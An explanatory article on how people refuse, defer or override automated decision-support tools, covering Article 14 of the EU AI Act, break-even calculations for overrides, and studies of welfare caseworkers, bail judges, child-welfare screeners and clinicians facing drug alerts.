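# Suspending, deferring and overriding automated decision support

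## Automated assessments and the ways of refusing them

A decision-support system is software that scores, ranks, flags or makes recommendations in cases that a person has to decide. Welfare offices can use it to pick claims for investigation, banks to grade loan applicants, employers to rank candidates, and hospitals to spot patients who are getting worse. The decision-maker is the caseworker, judge or doctor who uses the output, and the person assessed is the claimant, defendant or patient it is about.

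Sometimes the decision-maker should not follow the tool, and sometimes nobody should use it at all. A refusal mechanism is any built-in way to decide a case without the tool's output or against it. A caseworker uses one when clearing a single flagged claim, as does a ministry when it switches the whole tool off.

### From a score to a recommended action

Suppose a welfare office uses a tool that estimates, for each claim, the probability that the office has paid too much. This probability is the claim's score, and the office acts when the score is above a threshold. If an investigation costs €50 and recovers €200 whenever it finds an overpayment, the expected recovery at a probability p is €200p, which exceeds the cost when p is above 0.25. The office therefore sets the threshold at 0.25, and for a claim with a score of 0.30 the screen shows "investigate" as the recommended action.

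The score estimates a fact, but the threshold depends on a judgement about costs, and this judgement leaves out any burden an investigation places on the claimant. A caseworker can therefore believe the score and still have good reason to reject the recommendation.

A score is calibrated when events happen as often as the score implies. Suppose 200 claims have a score of 0.30 and the office spends €10,000 investigating them all. If investigators find 60 overpayments, which is 30%, the tool is calibrated at that score and the office recovers €12,000. If they find only 20, the office recovers €4,000, a loss of €6,000 where the score implied a gain of €2,000.

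A score that is calibrated on average can still be wrong for particular groups. Suppose 45 of the 60 overpayments are among 100 self-employed claimants and 15 are among 100 employees. The score of 0.30 is right for the pool but too low for the self-employed and too high for employees, and the office spends €5,000 on employees' claims to recover €3,000. That is a reason not to use the score for employees' claims, though not obviously a reason to scrap the tool. Calibration alone also does not make a tool useful, since one that gave every claim the office-wide average would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone choose between claims.

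An alarm threshold can fail even when the measurement is accurate. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, give the example of marathon runners, whose resting heart rates can be below the alarm limits that many hospitals use. The alarm keeps sounding for a healthy patient, and the sensible response is to discount it.

People misjudge automated assessments in two ways. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a tool's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a tool's output even when it is more accurate than the person's own judgement. For example, a caseworker who sees one incorrect flag may ignore the next fifty correct ones.

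The override rate is the share of recommendations that decision-makers depart from. It does not measure whether those departures correct errors or introduce them. If a tool's yes-or-no recommendations are right in 90 cases out of 100, two caseworkers can both have an override rate of 10% and get different results. A caseworker who overrides exactly the ten errors gets all 100 decisions right, while one who overrides ten correct recommendations gets 80 right.

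### The powers in Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, lists powers of refusal that a person overseeing a "high-risk" system should have. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring, law enforcement and the administration of justice. A tool can still be high-risk when a person signs off on its output. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) reports that the European Commission's draft guidance considers how much a system actually influences employment decisions, even where a person formally makes the final one.

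Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's definition of an AI system, which must infer from its input how to generate its output. A points table that officials wrote by hand may well fall outside this definition, and so outside the Act, although caseworkers can need a way to refuse its results too.

The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, is the consolidated version of 27 July 2026. Paragraph 4 concerns the way in which a provider (roughly, the developer) supplies the system to a deployer (the organisation that uses it). The people who oversee the system must be able to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

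- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- (b) stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide "in any particular situation, not to use" the system, or else "disregard, override or reverse" its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

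Points (d) and (e) set out the powers of refusal. The Act does not define the verbs in (d), but their ordinary meanings differ. A caseworker who does not use the tool decides without consulting it. One who disregards a flag gives it no weight, but may still investigate the claim for other reasons. Overriding means deciding against the recommendation, and reversing means undoing an output that has already had some effect. These powers apply to particular cases, whereas the stop power in (e) acts on the running system and so affects every case in the queue. A non-binding guide from AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency for AI supervision, treats the stop power as a requirement additional to (d). Under the guide, there must be a mechanism for deactivating the system, a procedure for doing so, or both.

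The powers in Article 14 belong to the people assigned to oversight, so the person assessed cannot use the article to demand a decision made without the tool. The article lets overseers stop the system but does not specify who decides the waiting cases or when the system may run again. The deployer's duty to suspend use in some circumstances comes from a different article.

The ability to override a system also depends on a person's standing in the organisation. The European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) reserves the word "operator" for someone with proper training and enough authority to override the system, and warns that adding a human does not by itself ensure better outcomes. A junior clerk with an override button but no such authority cannot override the system in practice.

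Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, left the wording of the article alone and moved its starting date. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives two dates for the high-risk rules:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses that Annex III of the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring;
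- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that the laws in Annex I already regulate, such as medical devices.

According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the legislators were responding to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. But they chose fixed dates, so a further delay in the standards would not automatically postpone the duties.

Under the amending regulation (published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database), a high-risk system already in use before the relevant date generally comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. But providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must take the steps needed to comply by 2 August 2030. A welfare agency with an unchanged high-risk tool could therefore use it until then without having to give its caseworkers any of the powers in Article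 14.

### Seven mechanisms

The Act's verbs describe what an overseer may do, but they don't cover refusals that start with the tool, the organisation's management or the person assessed. Seven terms cover the full range, and the welfare office can illustrate each of them.

In an override, a caseworker sees the tool's recommendation to investigate and decides otherwise in that case. In a deferral, the tool gives no decision on a claim and passes it to a person. In withholding, the office decides in advance not to show the output for certain cases or users, such as employees' claims. Postponement holds the output back until the caseworker has made a first judgement or gathered more facts. Suspension switches the whole tool off for a time, with conditions for switching it on again, and withdrawal takes it out of use for good. With an opt-out, the claimant chooses to have the case decided without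 the tool.

The table compares the ways of refusing an automated assessment. "How easily undone" refers to the refusal itself. The fallback is the staff and procedure used to decide cases when the tool is not in use.

| Mechanism | Who acts | How many cases | Before or after the output is seen | How easily undone | Who decides the case next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override | The decision-maker | One | After | Easily, until the decision takes effect | The same decision-maker |
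| Deferral | The tool, under a rule that people set beforehand | Every case that meets the rule | Before; there is no decision to see | Easily; a person can still ask for a score if the design allows it | The person who receives the case |
| Withholding | The organisation | A class of cases, or all the cases of certain users | Before | By a change of policy, usually not by the decision-maker | The usual decision-maker, without the output |
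| Postponement | The organisation, through the procedure it designs | Every case under that procedure | Before, and then the output appears | It ends by itself once the first step is complete | The same decision-maker, first without the output and then with it |
| Suspension | The organisation, or an authority with power over it | All cases for a time | Before, for new cases; staff may already have seen outputs in open ones | When the restart conditions hold | Fallback staff |
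| Withdrawal | The organisation, or an authority with power over it | All cases from then on | As for suspension | With difficulty; someone has to introduce the tool afresh | Fallback staff, permanently |
| Opt-out | The person assessed | That person's case or cases | Normally before | By opting back in, if the scheme allows it | A decision-maker without the tool |

"Withdrawal" has a different meaning in EU law. In the AI Act definitions that Osborne Clarke reproduces, it means keeping a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market. Taking a system out of service once deployers have it is closer to a "recall".

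Suppose a hospital tool calculates a risk score for every patient and files it behind a tab, and one doctor never opens the tab. She is not using the system, which is the first power in Article 14(4)(d), and AESIA likewise read that point as including a choice not to use a system in a particular situation. This is not an override, because she has seen no recommendation to depart from, and it is not withholding, because the hospital did not hide the score. It would be postponement only if she opened the tab after forming her own view. But the Act describes a decision made in each situation, and a doctor who has not heard of the tab has decided nothing. One who ignores it all year has in effect withdrawn the tool for her own patients, which is normally a choice for the hospital.

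A clinician who decides some cases without opening the tool's recommendation can make the override rate misleading. Suppose the tool issues 100 recommendations. She opens 60 and departs from six of them, and her decisions also differ from 12 of the 40 she never saw. If the hospital logs only final decisions, it will count 18 departures, an override rate of 18%. Among the recommendations she read, the rate is 10%. To learn from overrides, a hospital has to log whether anyone opened each recommendation.

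In the second case, a tool labels its output "low confidence" but still recommends discharge. A doctor who keeps the patient in is overriding the tool, because deferral requires that the tool give no decision. The distinction matters because a recommendation with a warning can still contribute to automation bias, while a blank field gives the doctor nothing to follow. The label must also be calibrated, since it doesn't help the doctor judge the recommendation if "low confidence" outputs turn out to be right as often as the others.

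Suppose the hospital now hides every recommendation that carries the label. The screen looks the same under deferral and withholding, and the difference between them is small. In practice, they can be distinguished by how the case is selected. It is deferral if the tool's own estimate of uncertainty selects the case, and withholding if the hospital named a category beforehand, such as all patients under 16.

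### Consent and veto

The effect of any of these mechanisms depends on what happens when nobody acts. Researchers use levels of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic, to describe how people and machines divide work. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, explain that one process can have different levels at different stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A tool might collect the files automatically and leave the analysis to a person.

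Holmberg and colleagues argue, on conceptual rather than experimental grounds, that designers often automate a decision when they mean to support it. If a tool opens with a recommendation, it has already analysed the evidence and selected an answer, and the person becomes a supervisor who works backwards from that answer. The person stays in charge of the analysis when the tool only lays out evidence for and against several hypotheses. Asking for the person's own judgement first may restore some engagement, but they point out that the person must still make sense of the output afterwards.

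At the last stage, when the decision is carried out, the most important distinction for refusal is whether the tool needs a person's consent to act or acts unless a person vetoes it within a set time. Suppose the welfare office's tool drafts 1,000 letters a week that stop payments, and the staff have time to read 300. If the tool needs consent, the other 700 letters wait and those claimants keep receiving payments in the meantime. If it acts unless vetoed, the 700 letters go out unread. In both cases the office can truthfully say that a caseworker has the power to override the tool, and the override rate among the 300 letters may be identical.

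The doctor who never opens the tab is in effect refusing the tool's recommendations if it acts only with consent, but she lets them all through if it acts unless vetoed. Under a veto rule, the "low confidence" discharge also takes effect unless someone reads the warning in time.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes close to imposing a consent rule on remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance by comparing, for example, their faces with a database. In the European Commission's published text, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Article 14 does not impose a consent rule on high-risk systems in general.

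## When overriding a recommendation improves the decision

A caseworker who can override recommendations still has to choose which ones to reject. The argument that overriding improves decisions has three premises: the caseworker knows facts the tool lacks, she can tell when those facts matter, and she acts on them rather than on bias.

Few people dispute that decision-makers have information that a tool lacks. A risk tool uses only the fields in a database, while a judge also hears the lawyers and sees the defendant. A judge could in principle also predict better than the tool from the same data. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, point out that many pretrial tools are deliberately simple, so a judge who gives more weight to a defendant's parole status than the tool does may be right. But this is hard to do. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova,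 in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, cite decades of research showing that statistical models can outperform human experts at prediction, so the case for overriding a tool rests mostly on the decision-maker's extra information.

The best-known example comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared clinicians' judgements with statistical formulas in the 1950s. A formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. She should ignore the formula, however good its record, because it does not account for broken legs and a man who has just broken his leg is very unlikely to go.

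Most extra facts are weaker evidence than a broken leg. Suppose the formula is right on 90% of evenings, so the odds that it is wrong tonight are 1 to 9. A new fact multiplies those odds by how many times more common it is on evenings when the formula is wrong than on evenings when it is right. If a broken leg is 100 times as common on the wrong evenings, the odds become 100 to 9, and the probability that the formula is wrong is about 92%. If the observer knows only that the man sounded tired on the phone, which is three times as common on the wrong evenings, the odds become 3 to 9, and he still goes out three times in four. An observer who overrides the formula because the man sounded tired will be wrong on most such evenings, even though the tiredness is real, is missing from the formula and makes staying at home more likely.

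### The break-even condition

The same reasoning gives a test for a whole set of overrides. Take a yes-or-no decision in which both kinds of error cost the same. Decision-makers override a share q of all cases, and in a share p of those overrides the tool was wrong. Each override of a wrong recommendation adds a correct decision, and each override of a right one removes a correct decision. The change in accuracy is

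qp − q(1 − p) = q(2p − 1),

which is positive only when p is above one half.

Suppose a tool errs in 20% of 1,000 cases, and people override 100 of them, 40 rightly. Random overrides would have caught about 20 errors, so these people catch twice as many errors as chance would. But they also turn 60 right answers into wrong ones, so correct decisions fall from 800 to 780. That is a loss of 2 percentage points, which matches the formula: 0.1 × (0.8 − 1) = −0.02.

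Some skill at spotting errors is therefore not enough, and more accurate tools require more of it. If the tool's error rate is e, random overrides are right with probability e, so a decision-maker's overrides must be right 1/(2e) times as often as random ones just to match the tool's accuracy. Useful overrides are also limited in number, because only a share e of cases contains errors. Even someone who catches every error will be less accurate than the tool alone if she overrides more than 2e of all cases.

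| Tool's error rate | How many times better than chance overrides must be | Override rate above which accuracy must fall |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 10% |
| 10% | 5 | 20% |
| 20% | 2.5 | 40% |
| 40% | 1.25 | 80% |

Wrongly overriding a recommendation and wrongly following one seldom do equal harm. Let p be the probability that the tool is wrong, g the gain from overriding it when it is wrong, and l the loss from overriding it when it is right. Overriding improves the outcome on average when pg > (1 − p)l, or equivalently when p > l/(g + l). If g and l are equal, this threshold is one half.

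In the welfare office, an investigation costs €50 and recovers €200 if the claimant was overpaid. Clearing a flagged claim saves €50 if the claim was correct and forgoes €150 if it was not, so clearing it saves money on average only if p, the probability that the override is right, is above 150/200, or 75%. A caseworker who clears 100 flagged claims and is right about 60 of them gets 20 more cases right than the tool did, but loses the office €3,000. Investigating a claim that the tool passed is worthwhile if p is above 25%.

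These thresholds depend on which costs people count. If the office values the burden a needless investigation puts on a claimant at €100, then clearing a correct claim gains €150, the break-even point falls to 50%, and the same 100 overrides are worth €3,000. Evaluators therefore have to separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about costs before they can judge anyone's skill.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

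Working out p requires knowing whether the tool was wrong in each case. A judge who releases a defendant against a recommendation to detain will learn whether the defendant misses his court date, but a judge who detains a defendant against a recommendation to release will never learn what the defendant would have done. Researchers call this problem selective labels, because the decision determines which outcomes (the "labels" in a dataset) can be observed.

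The gap can be large enough that the data can't show whether overrides helped. Suppose a judge makes 100 overrides, 50 towards release and 50 towards detention, and 30 of the 50 people she releases don't offend. If all 50 detained defendants would have offended, she was right 80 times and made 60 more correct decisions than the tool. If none would have, she was right 30 times and made 40 fewer. Her record is the same in both cases. Angelova and colleagues did a similar calculation with real bail data, first assuming that no detained defendant would have offended and then that all of them would have. The share of judges who did worse than the tool ranged from 0% to 98%, depending on the assumption.

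Selective labels weaken findings about accuracy far more than findings about who was detained or investigated. Court records contain every detention, so a researcher can fully measure a racial gap in detention, but cannot tell from the records whether differences in behaviour would have justified the gap.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to test whether staff can tell when a score is wrong. Call workers there take reports of possible child abuse or neglect and decide which families to investigate. In August 2016 they began to use the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Its first version, used until November 2018, drew on county records to estimate each child's chance of being reported again and chance of being placed outside the home by the authorities. The tool converted these estimates into scores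 from 1 to 20 and displayed the highest. If any child had a placement score of 18 or more, the screen showed a "mandatory" flag, but with a supervisor's approval staff could still decline to investigate.

For more than a year, some live database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool displayed wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the correct score for each case. Their sample contained 11,802 reports for which staff saw a score and could choose whether to investigate. If call workers had only followed the displayed score, cases with the same displayed score would have had the same chance of an investigation, whatever their correct score.

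Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, call workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. The results of the investigations supported these choices, as the agency opened a case for more than half of the families with understated scores, compared with 15% of the rest. Staff investigated cases that should have been flagged as mandatory as often as cases that were flagged, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

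Staff were less successful at overriding scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of the cases with a mandatory flag, and 57% of those flagged by mistake. Below the highest scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that staff discounted inflated scores.

Fogliato and colleagues later re-analysed the episode with a regression that controlled for the month, the individual call worker and the type of allegation. They again found that staff compensated for understated scores. Only 41 cases had a mistaken flag, too few to conclude much, but staff seem to have investigated these more readily than the families' later outcomes warranted, which may be a sign of automation bias.

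The fault also did not affect scores at random. Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict from a case's other features how far its score was off, so families with understated scores may have been in more obvious danger than other families with the same correct score. Selective labels also limit the study, because the agency opens a case only after an investigation. The results are therefore better evidence for overrides that led to an investigation than for overrides that prevented one.

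The staff managed this because they still had the original records, which contained the correct family history, and many had learned to read those records before the tool existed. This is close to a broken-leg case, since the missing fact was decisive and easy to look up. It shows that experienced staff can protect families from a malfunctioning tool, which is a different task from outperforming one that works properly.

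### Racial gaps and accuracy at the same hotline

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compares child welfare staff's decisions between August 2016 and May 2018 with a hypothetical rule of investigating every child with a correct score of 15 or more. Under the rule, 71% of Black children and 51% of white children would have been investigated, a gap of 20 percentage points. The staff, who could see the tool's output, investigated 61.8% and 52.8%, a gap of 9 points.

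The size of the reduction depends on the rule. A threshold of 15 gives the second-largest gap of any threshold between 10 and 20, but the staff's gap was smaller than the tool's at every threshold in that range. Fogliato and colleagues used a somewhat different sample and held the overall share of investigations constant. They found a gap between Black children and all others of 15 points for the tool alone and 9 with staff. Staff narrowed the gap between poorer neighbourhoods and others even more. The tool alone would have led to investigations in 65% of cases in poorer neighbourhoods and 54% elsewhere, while staff investigated 58% and 57%.

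To find out how this happened, Cheng and colleagues watched and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors. Most of their examples concern facts that the tool left out or handled badly:

- One family had a score of 20, but the child was already in custody, so an investigation would have served no purpose.
- A mother had allegedly withheld her daughter's prescribed psychiatric medicine. The tool rated the risk as low, and the caseworker wanted an investigation because of the allegation and an earlier one like it.
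- Staff had just investigated a family and found nothing wrong when an anonymous caller repeated the same complaint, and the tool again gave a high score.

Several workers also thought the tool scored families who used public services too high, because those families leave more records than people who pay for private therapists. If Black families have more contact with public services, a worker who discounts such records narrows the racial gap without considering race. Some workers did consider race, to allow for biased reporting by the public.

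The staff were less accurate than the rule, however. Cheng and colleagues counted a decision to investigate as correct if the authorities removed the child within two years or someone reported the child again within two months, and a decision not to investigate as correct if neither happened. By this measure, the rule was right for 51.0% of children and the staff for 46.5%. Their figures imply that staff departed from the rule for about 36% of children. Under the break-even formula, a loss of 4.5 points means that the staff were right in roughly 44% of these disagreements, short of the half they needed to match the rule.

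There are good reasons not to judge the staff by this result. The rule was wrong for 49% of children, which casts doubt on the measure as well as the rule. Selective labels distort the measure, because Cheng and colleagues had to judge the rule by what happened after the staff's decisions. If the rule recommended an investigation and the staff did not investigate, their decision probably made the child less likely to enter foster care and more likely to be the subject of another report.

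The workers were also trying to predict something other than foster care within two years. They asked whether there was food in the fridge, whether the parents were using drugs and whether the child felt safe. They considered foster care a poor proxy for these concerns, since some teenagers enter care after a quarrel with their parents and without any abuse. The finding about the racial gap is more reliable because measuring the gap requires no information about later outcomes. But a smaller gap is an improvement only to the extent that the larger one was unwarranted, and the hotline's data cannot show whether it was.

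### Sessions with and without a score

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a different tool in a large county in the western United States. Small teams there meet in the morning or afternoon and spend about 15 minutes on each report. From December 2021, a technical constraint meant that only morning teams could see the tool's risk score. The score estimates the chance that the authorities will remove the child within two years. By design, it ignores the current allegation, which the team reads for itself.

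Access to the score seems to have changed little. Haim and Vaithianathan report fewer investigations of low-risk families and no effect for high-risk families. The effects faded over time, even though teams consulted the score more often, and they cannot tell whether staff had learned from it or started to ignore it. In their fullest model, the extra reduction for the "low" risk band was about 7 percentage points, statistically significant only at the 10% level.

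The study's abstract describes a difference-in-differences analysis, which would compare the change in morning decisions after the tool arrived with the change in afternoon decisions. According to the limitations section, this was impossible because unreliable timestamps meant that morning and afternoon sessions in the earlier period couldn't be separated. The sessions also differed from each other. Morning teams sent 48% of reports for further assessment and afternoon teams sent 37%, although the average risk score was 11 in both. Without separate earlier data for each session, it is hard to know how much of any difference comes from the tool.

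Haim and Vaithianathan also describe a randomised trial by Grimon and Mills, in which a similar tool improved the accuracy of interventions and reduced the injuries that hospitals reported. Hospitals can record injuries whether or not anyone has investigated the family, so selective labels bias this result less. The trial shows that staff can do better with a tool than without one, but testing whether overrides help requires comparing staff who may override the tool with the tool alone.

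### Bail judges against the tool

Angelova and colleagues made that comparison for bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city. Their data cover October 2016 to March 2020, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. A tool there predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again before trial, and recommends release or detention. The law allows the judges to consider only the risk of such misconduct, so there is much less of the dispute over aims that makes the hotline results hard to interpret.

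The researchers first had to separate a judge's skill from her strictness. They did so by holding the release rate fixed. Suppose a judge releases 80% of her defendants, and 18% of those commit misconduct. The question is what the misconduct rate would be if the tool released the 80% with the lowest scores. For each judge j they calculate

Δ = M(judge j) − M(tool, at judge j's release rate),

where M is the rate of misconduct among released defendants. If the tool's rate is 16%, then Δ is 2 points and her discretion has made matters worse. A judge who is stricter than the tool, but ranks defendants in the same order, has a Δ of zero.

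Selective labels make the second term hard to estimate, because the tool would release some people whom judges detained, and their behavior on release was never observed. But the city assigns judges to defendants roughly at random, so each judge faces a similar mix of people. Lenient judges release nearly everyone below a given score. The researchers traced how misconduct changes from strict judges to lenient ones and used this to estimate what it would be if a judge released everyone in that group. The estimate is an extrapolation, though the results were similar with other extrapolation methods and other definitions of misconduct.

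About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it. On average, their discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15% of the average rate. Nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. About 10% of the judges did better than the tool on both accuracy and fairness when they overrode it.

Skilled and unskilled judges overrode the tool about equally often, and for defendants with similar risk scores and other recorded characteristics. A court that monitored only override rates could not distinguish the two groups of judges. Both groups also had similar years of experience and political affiliations, though the skilled judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

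The skilled judges differed from the others in how they handled facts outside the tool. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when setting money bail, while the others gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges put too much weight on an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They also overreacted to recent events. After hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they detained more low-risk defendants, but misconduct did not detectably fall. All the judges had extra facts, so for most of them the argument for override fails at its second or third premise.

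Officials who advise the judges can also recommend an override, with a supervisor's approval. They did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favour of detention. Selective labels hide mistaken detentions, because nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have come to court.

Following a tool's recommendations more often does not necessarily improve decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, but misconduct changed little.

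Overrides widened a racial gap in Kentucky bail decisions after judges began to receive risk assessments, according to a study by Alex Albright. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise the study as finding that judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones, and that judges in whiter counties followed the tool more closely. For example, if the tool recommends release for 100 Black and 100 white defendants, and judges detain 30 of the Black defendants and 20 of the white defendants, the overrides alone create a gap of 10 percentage points. Cheng and colleagues report from the same study that judges using the tool produced wider disparities than either the tool's recommendations or the judges' own earlier decisions.

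Camner McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, describes how adding recommendations changed judges' bail decisions even where the predictions stayed the same. The agency that sets the cutoff between "release" and "detain" therefore influences who gets bail and decides which of the judges' choices count as overrides.

### Hiring, medicine and sentencing

Evidence from hiring agrees with the bail study. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), cited by Angelova and colleagues, found that managers who often overrode recommendations made worse hires overall. The selective labels problem applies here too, because an employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have performed. Comparing each manager's hires as a group partly avoids this problem, but it does not show which individual overrides were mistakes. Some managers who override often may do it well, as some of the bail judges did.

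Written guidelines raise the same question as software recommendations, and doctors have a mixed record when they depart from them. According to Angelova and colleagues, Abaluck and co-authors found that most departures from guidelines for atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder, had no justification in measurable differences between patients. Many physicians did no better than random. But Finkelstein and co-authors found that physicians and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people do. Doctors have a strong reason to choose well for their own families, so these departures may reflect expertise that the guidelines lack.

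Shop managers can improve on a stock-ordering system when they account for something it leaves out. Fogliato and colleagues cite research in which managers allowed for the cost of handling goods in the store, which the system's objective did not include. Scoring those managers only on that objective would have counted some good decisions as errors.

Maryland's sentencing recommendations provide a test much like the one at the hotline, because people had miscalculated some of them. Bushway and colleagues examined how judges responded to the mistaken recommendations. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high, but were more likely to go along with recommendations for violent offences that were too low.

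## What makes overriding easy, costly or impossible

A decision-maker who can tell that a recommendation is wrong still has to get her own decision into the system. That may take one click, a phone call to another department or an argument with her manager, and some software doesn't allow it. A formal right to override is of little use if she has no time to exercise it or expects her employer to punish her for doing so.

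The break-even condition for overrides shows how such costs change decisions. With g as the gain from a right override and l as the loss from a wrong one, a cost of k in time and effort for every override raises the threshold from l/(g + l) to

(l + k)/(g + l).

At the welfare office, clearing a flagged claim gains €50 (g) if the claim is valid and loses €150 (l) if it isn't, so a caseworker should be at least 75% sure that a claim is valid before she clears it. If clearing it also means filling in a form that takes €20 worth of her time, this threshold rises to 85%. If the paperwork costs more than €50, clearing the claim isn't worthwhile even when she is certain it is valid.

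Designers determine how hard a recommendation is to override by choosing what a user must do to get past it. The table lists six designs, ordered from the easiest override to the hardest.

| Design | What the user must do to override | Who can let the decision through |
|---|---|---|
| One-click dismissal | Close the alert | The user |
| Required reason | Pick a reason from a list, or type one | The user |
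| Password | Obtain a code and enter it | The user, or the colleague who gives out the code |
| Second signature | Get someone more senior to approve | The approver |
| Hard stop | Leave the screen and use another route, such as phoning the pharmacy | Someone outside the software |
| No alternative path | Nothing will work | Nobody |

The order is only rough, since a password that a pharmacist gives out by phone can take longer to get than a signature from a supervisor at the next desk. Studies define "hard stop" differently. Here it means an alert that blocks an action and that the user cannot dismiss at the point of decision. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* uses it for any alert that a prescriber has to respond to before moving on, which would include an alert that requires the prescriber to enter a reason.

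### Drug alerts that doctors can click away

Most of the evidence on these designs comes from medicine. When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, the software can check it against the patient's other drugs, allergies and kidney function, and show an alert if it finds a problem. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of such alerts and found that clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of the alerts.

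A high override rate can be appropriate when most alerts are irrelevant. If 95 of every 100 are, a doctor who reads each one for 30 seconds takes 50 minutes to find the five that matter. A doctor who dismisses them all unread is right about 95 but misses those five. Researchers call this habit "alert fatigue", and letting doctors dismiss alerts with one click does nothing to prevent it.

In the studies in the review, assessors, usually pharmacists or physicians, also judged whether the overrides were appropriate by comparing the doctors' reasons with guidelines and patients' charts. The share they considered appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. The range was 63.4% to 100% for drug-allergy alerts and 0% to 95% for alerts about interactions between two drugs.

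Some of this spread probably arises because each research team wrote its own review criteria. Reviewers within a team agreed closely, with kappas of 0.79 to 0.97 (kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance), but we can't tell from that whether two teams would have judged the same override alike. Only five of the 23 studies looked at harm from drugs, and Poly and colleagues list all five as finding more of it after inappropriate overrides.

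Even alerts that are easy to ignore may change what doctors prescribe. In *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025) reviewed 69 studies, of which 58 reported better prescribing. Those 58 included all four studies that used only passive alerts, which need no response. But none of those four was a randomised trial, and randomised trials found a benefit less often (8 of 13, compared with 50 of the 56 other studies). Most of the studies were also of poor quality, and 58 of the 69 did not report what happened to patients.

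### What a required reason adds

In 36 primary-care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, doctors have to give a reason when they override a serious drug-interaction alert. They can pick one from a list, such as "will monitor as recommended", or choose "other" and type their own. The hospital group had already removed many unimportant warnings, but Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) found in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* that the system still generated 24,849 interaction alerts in three years and that prescribers overrode 60% of them.

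Researchers examined eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates. They considered 338 of the 496, or about 68%, appropriate. Because the sample came only from the prescribers who overrode most often, the figure does not describe prescribers in general.

Whether it is good enough for 68.2% of overrides to be right depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If both kinds do equal harm, overrides need to be right more than half the time, and 68.2% is well above that. But these alerts warn of interactions likely to cause serious injury. If wrongly dismissing one does three times as much harm as needlessly changing a prescription, overrides need to be right more than 75% of the time, so 68.2% is too low.

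The reasons prescribers gave were often unreliable. In 121 of the appropriate overrides, the prescriber had promised to monitor the patient. Slight and colleagues checked the medical records and found evidence of monitoring in only 43 of these cases, although the alert screen let prescribers order the tests. In 80 of the 496 overrides, the prescriber had chosen "other" and typed nothing.

Giving a required reason therefore took these prescribers a few seconds and made the treatment look more careful in the record than it was. The reasons could still be useful if somebody followed them up. A clinic that compared each promise to monitor with the laboratory's records would have found most of the missing tests.

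### Passwords and second signatures

Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan makes overriding drug interaction alerts laborious. When a doctor orders two drugs that the manufacturers say should not be used together, the software blocks the order until the doctor phones a pharmacist for a password, which changes daily, and enters it with a reason. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) examined a year of these alerts. Counting repeated alerts for the same doctor, patient and drugs as one case, it found 170 cases. Doctors cancelled the order in 59 and overrode the alert in 111 (65.3%).

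This is close to the override rate in the Harvard practices, where doctors only had to give a reason. But the two systems warned about different things, and nobody measured what Hokkaido's doctors would have done without the password. The study shows that doctors often still override a warning after a phone call, so carelessness cannot explain every override. The most commonly overridden warnings were about combining statins and fibrates, two kinds of drug that lower blood fats, and doctors may well have combined them on purpose.

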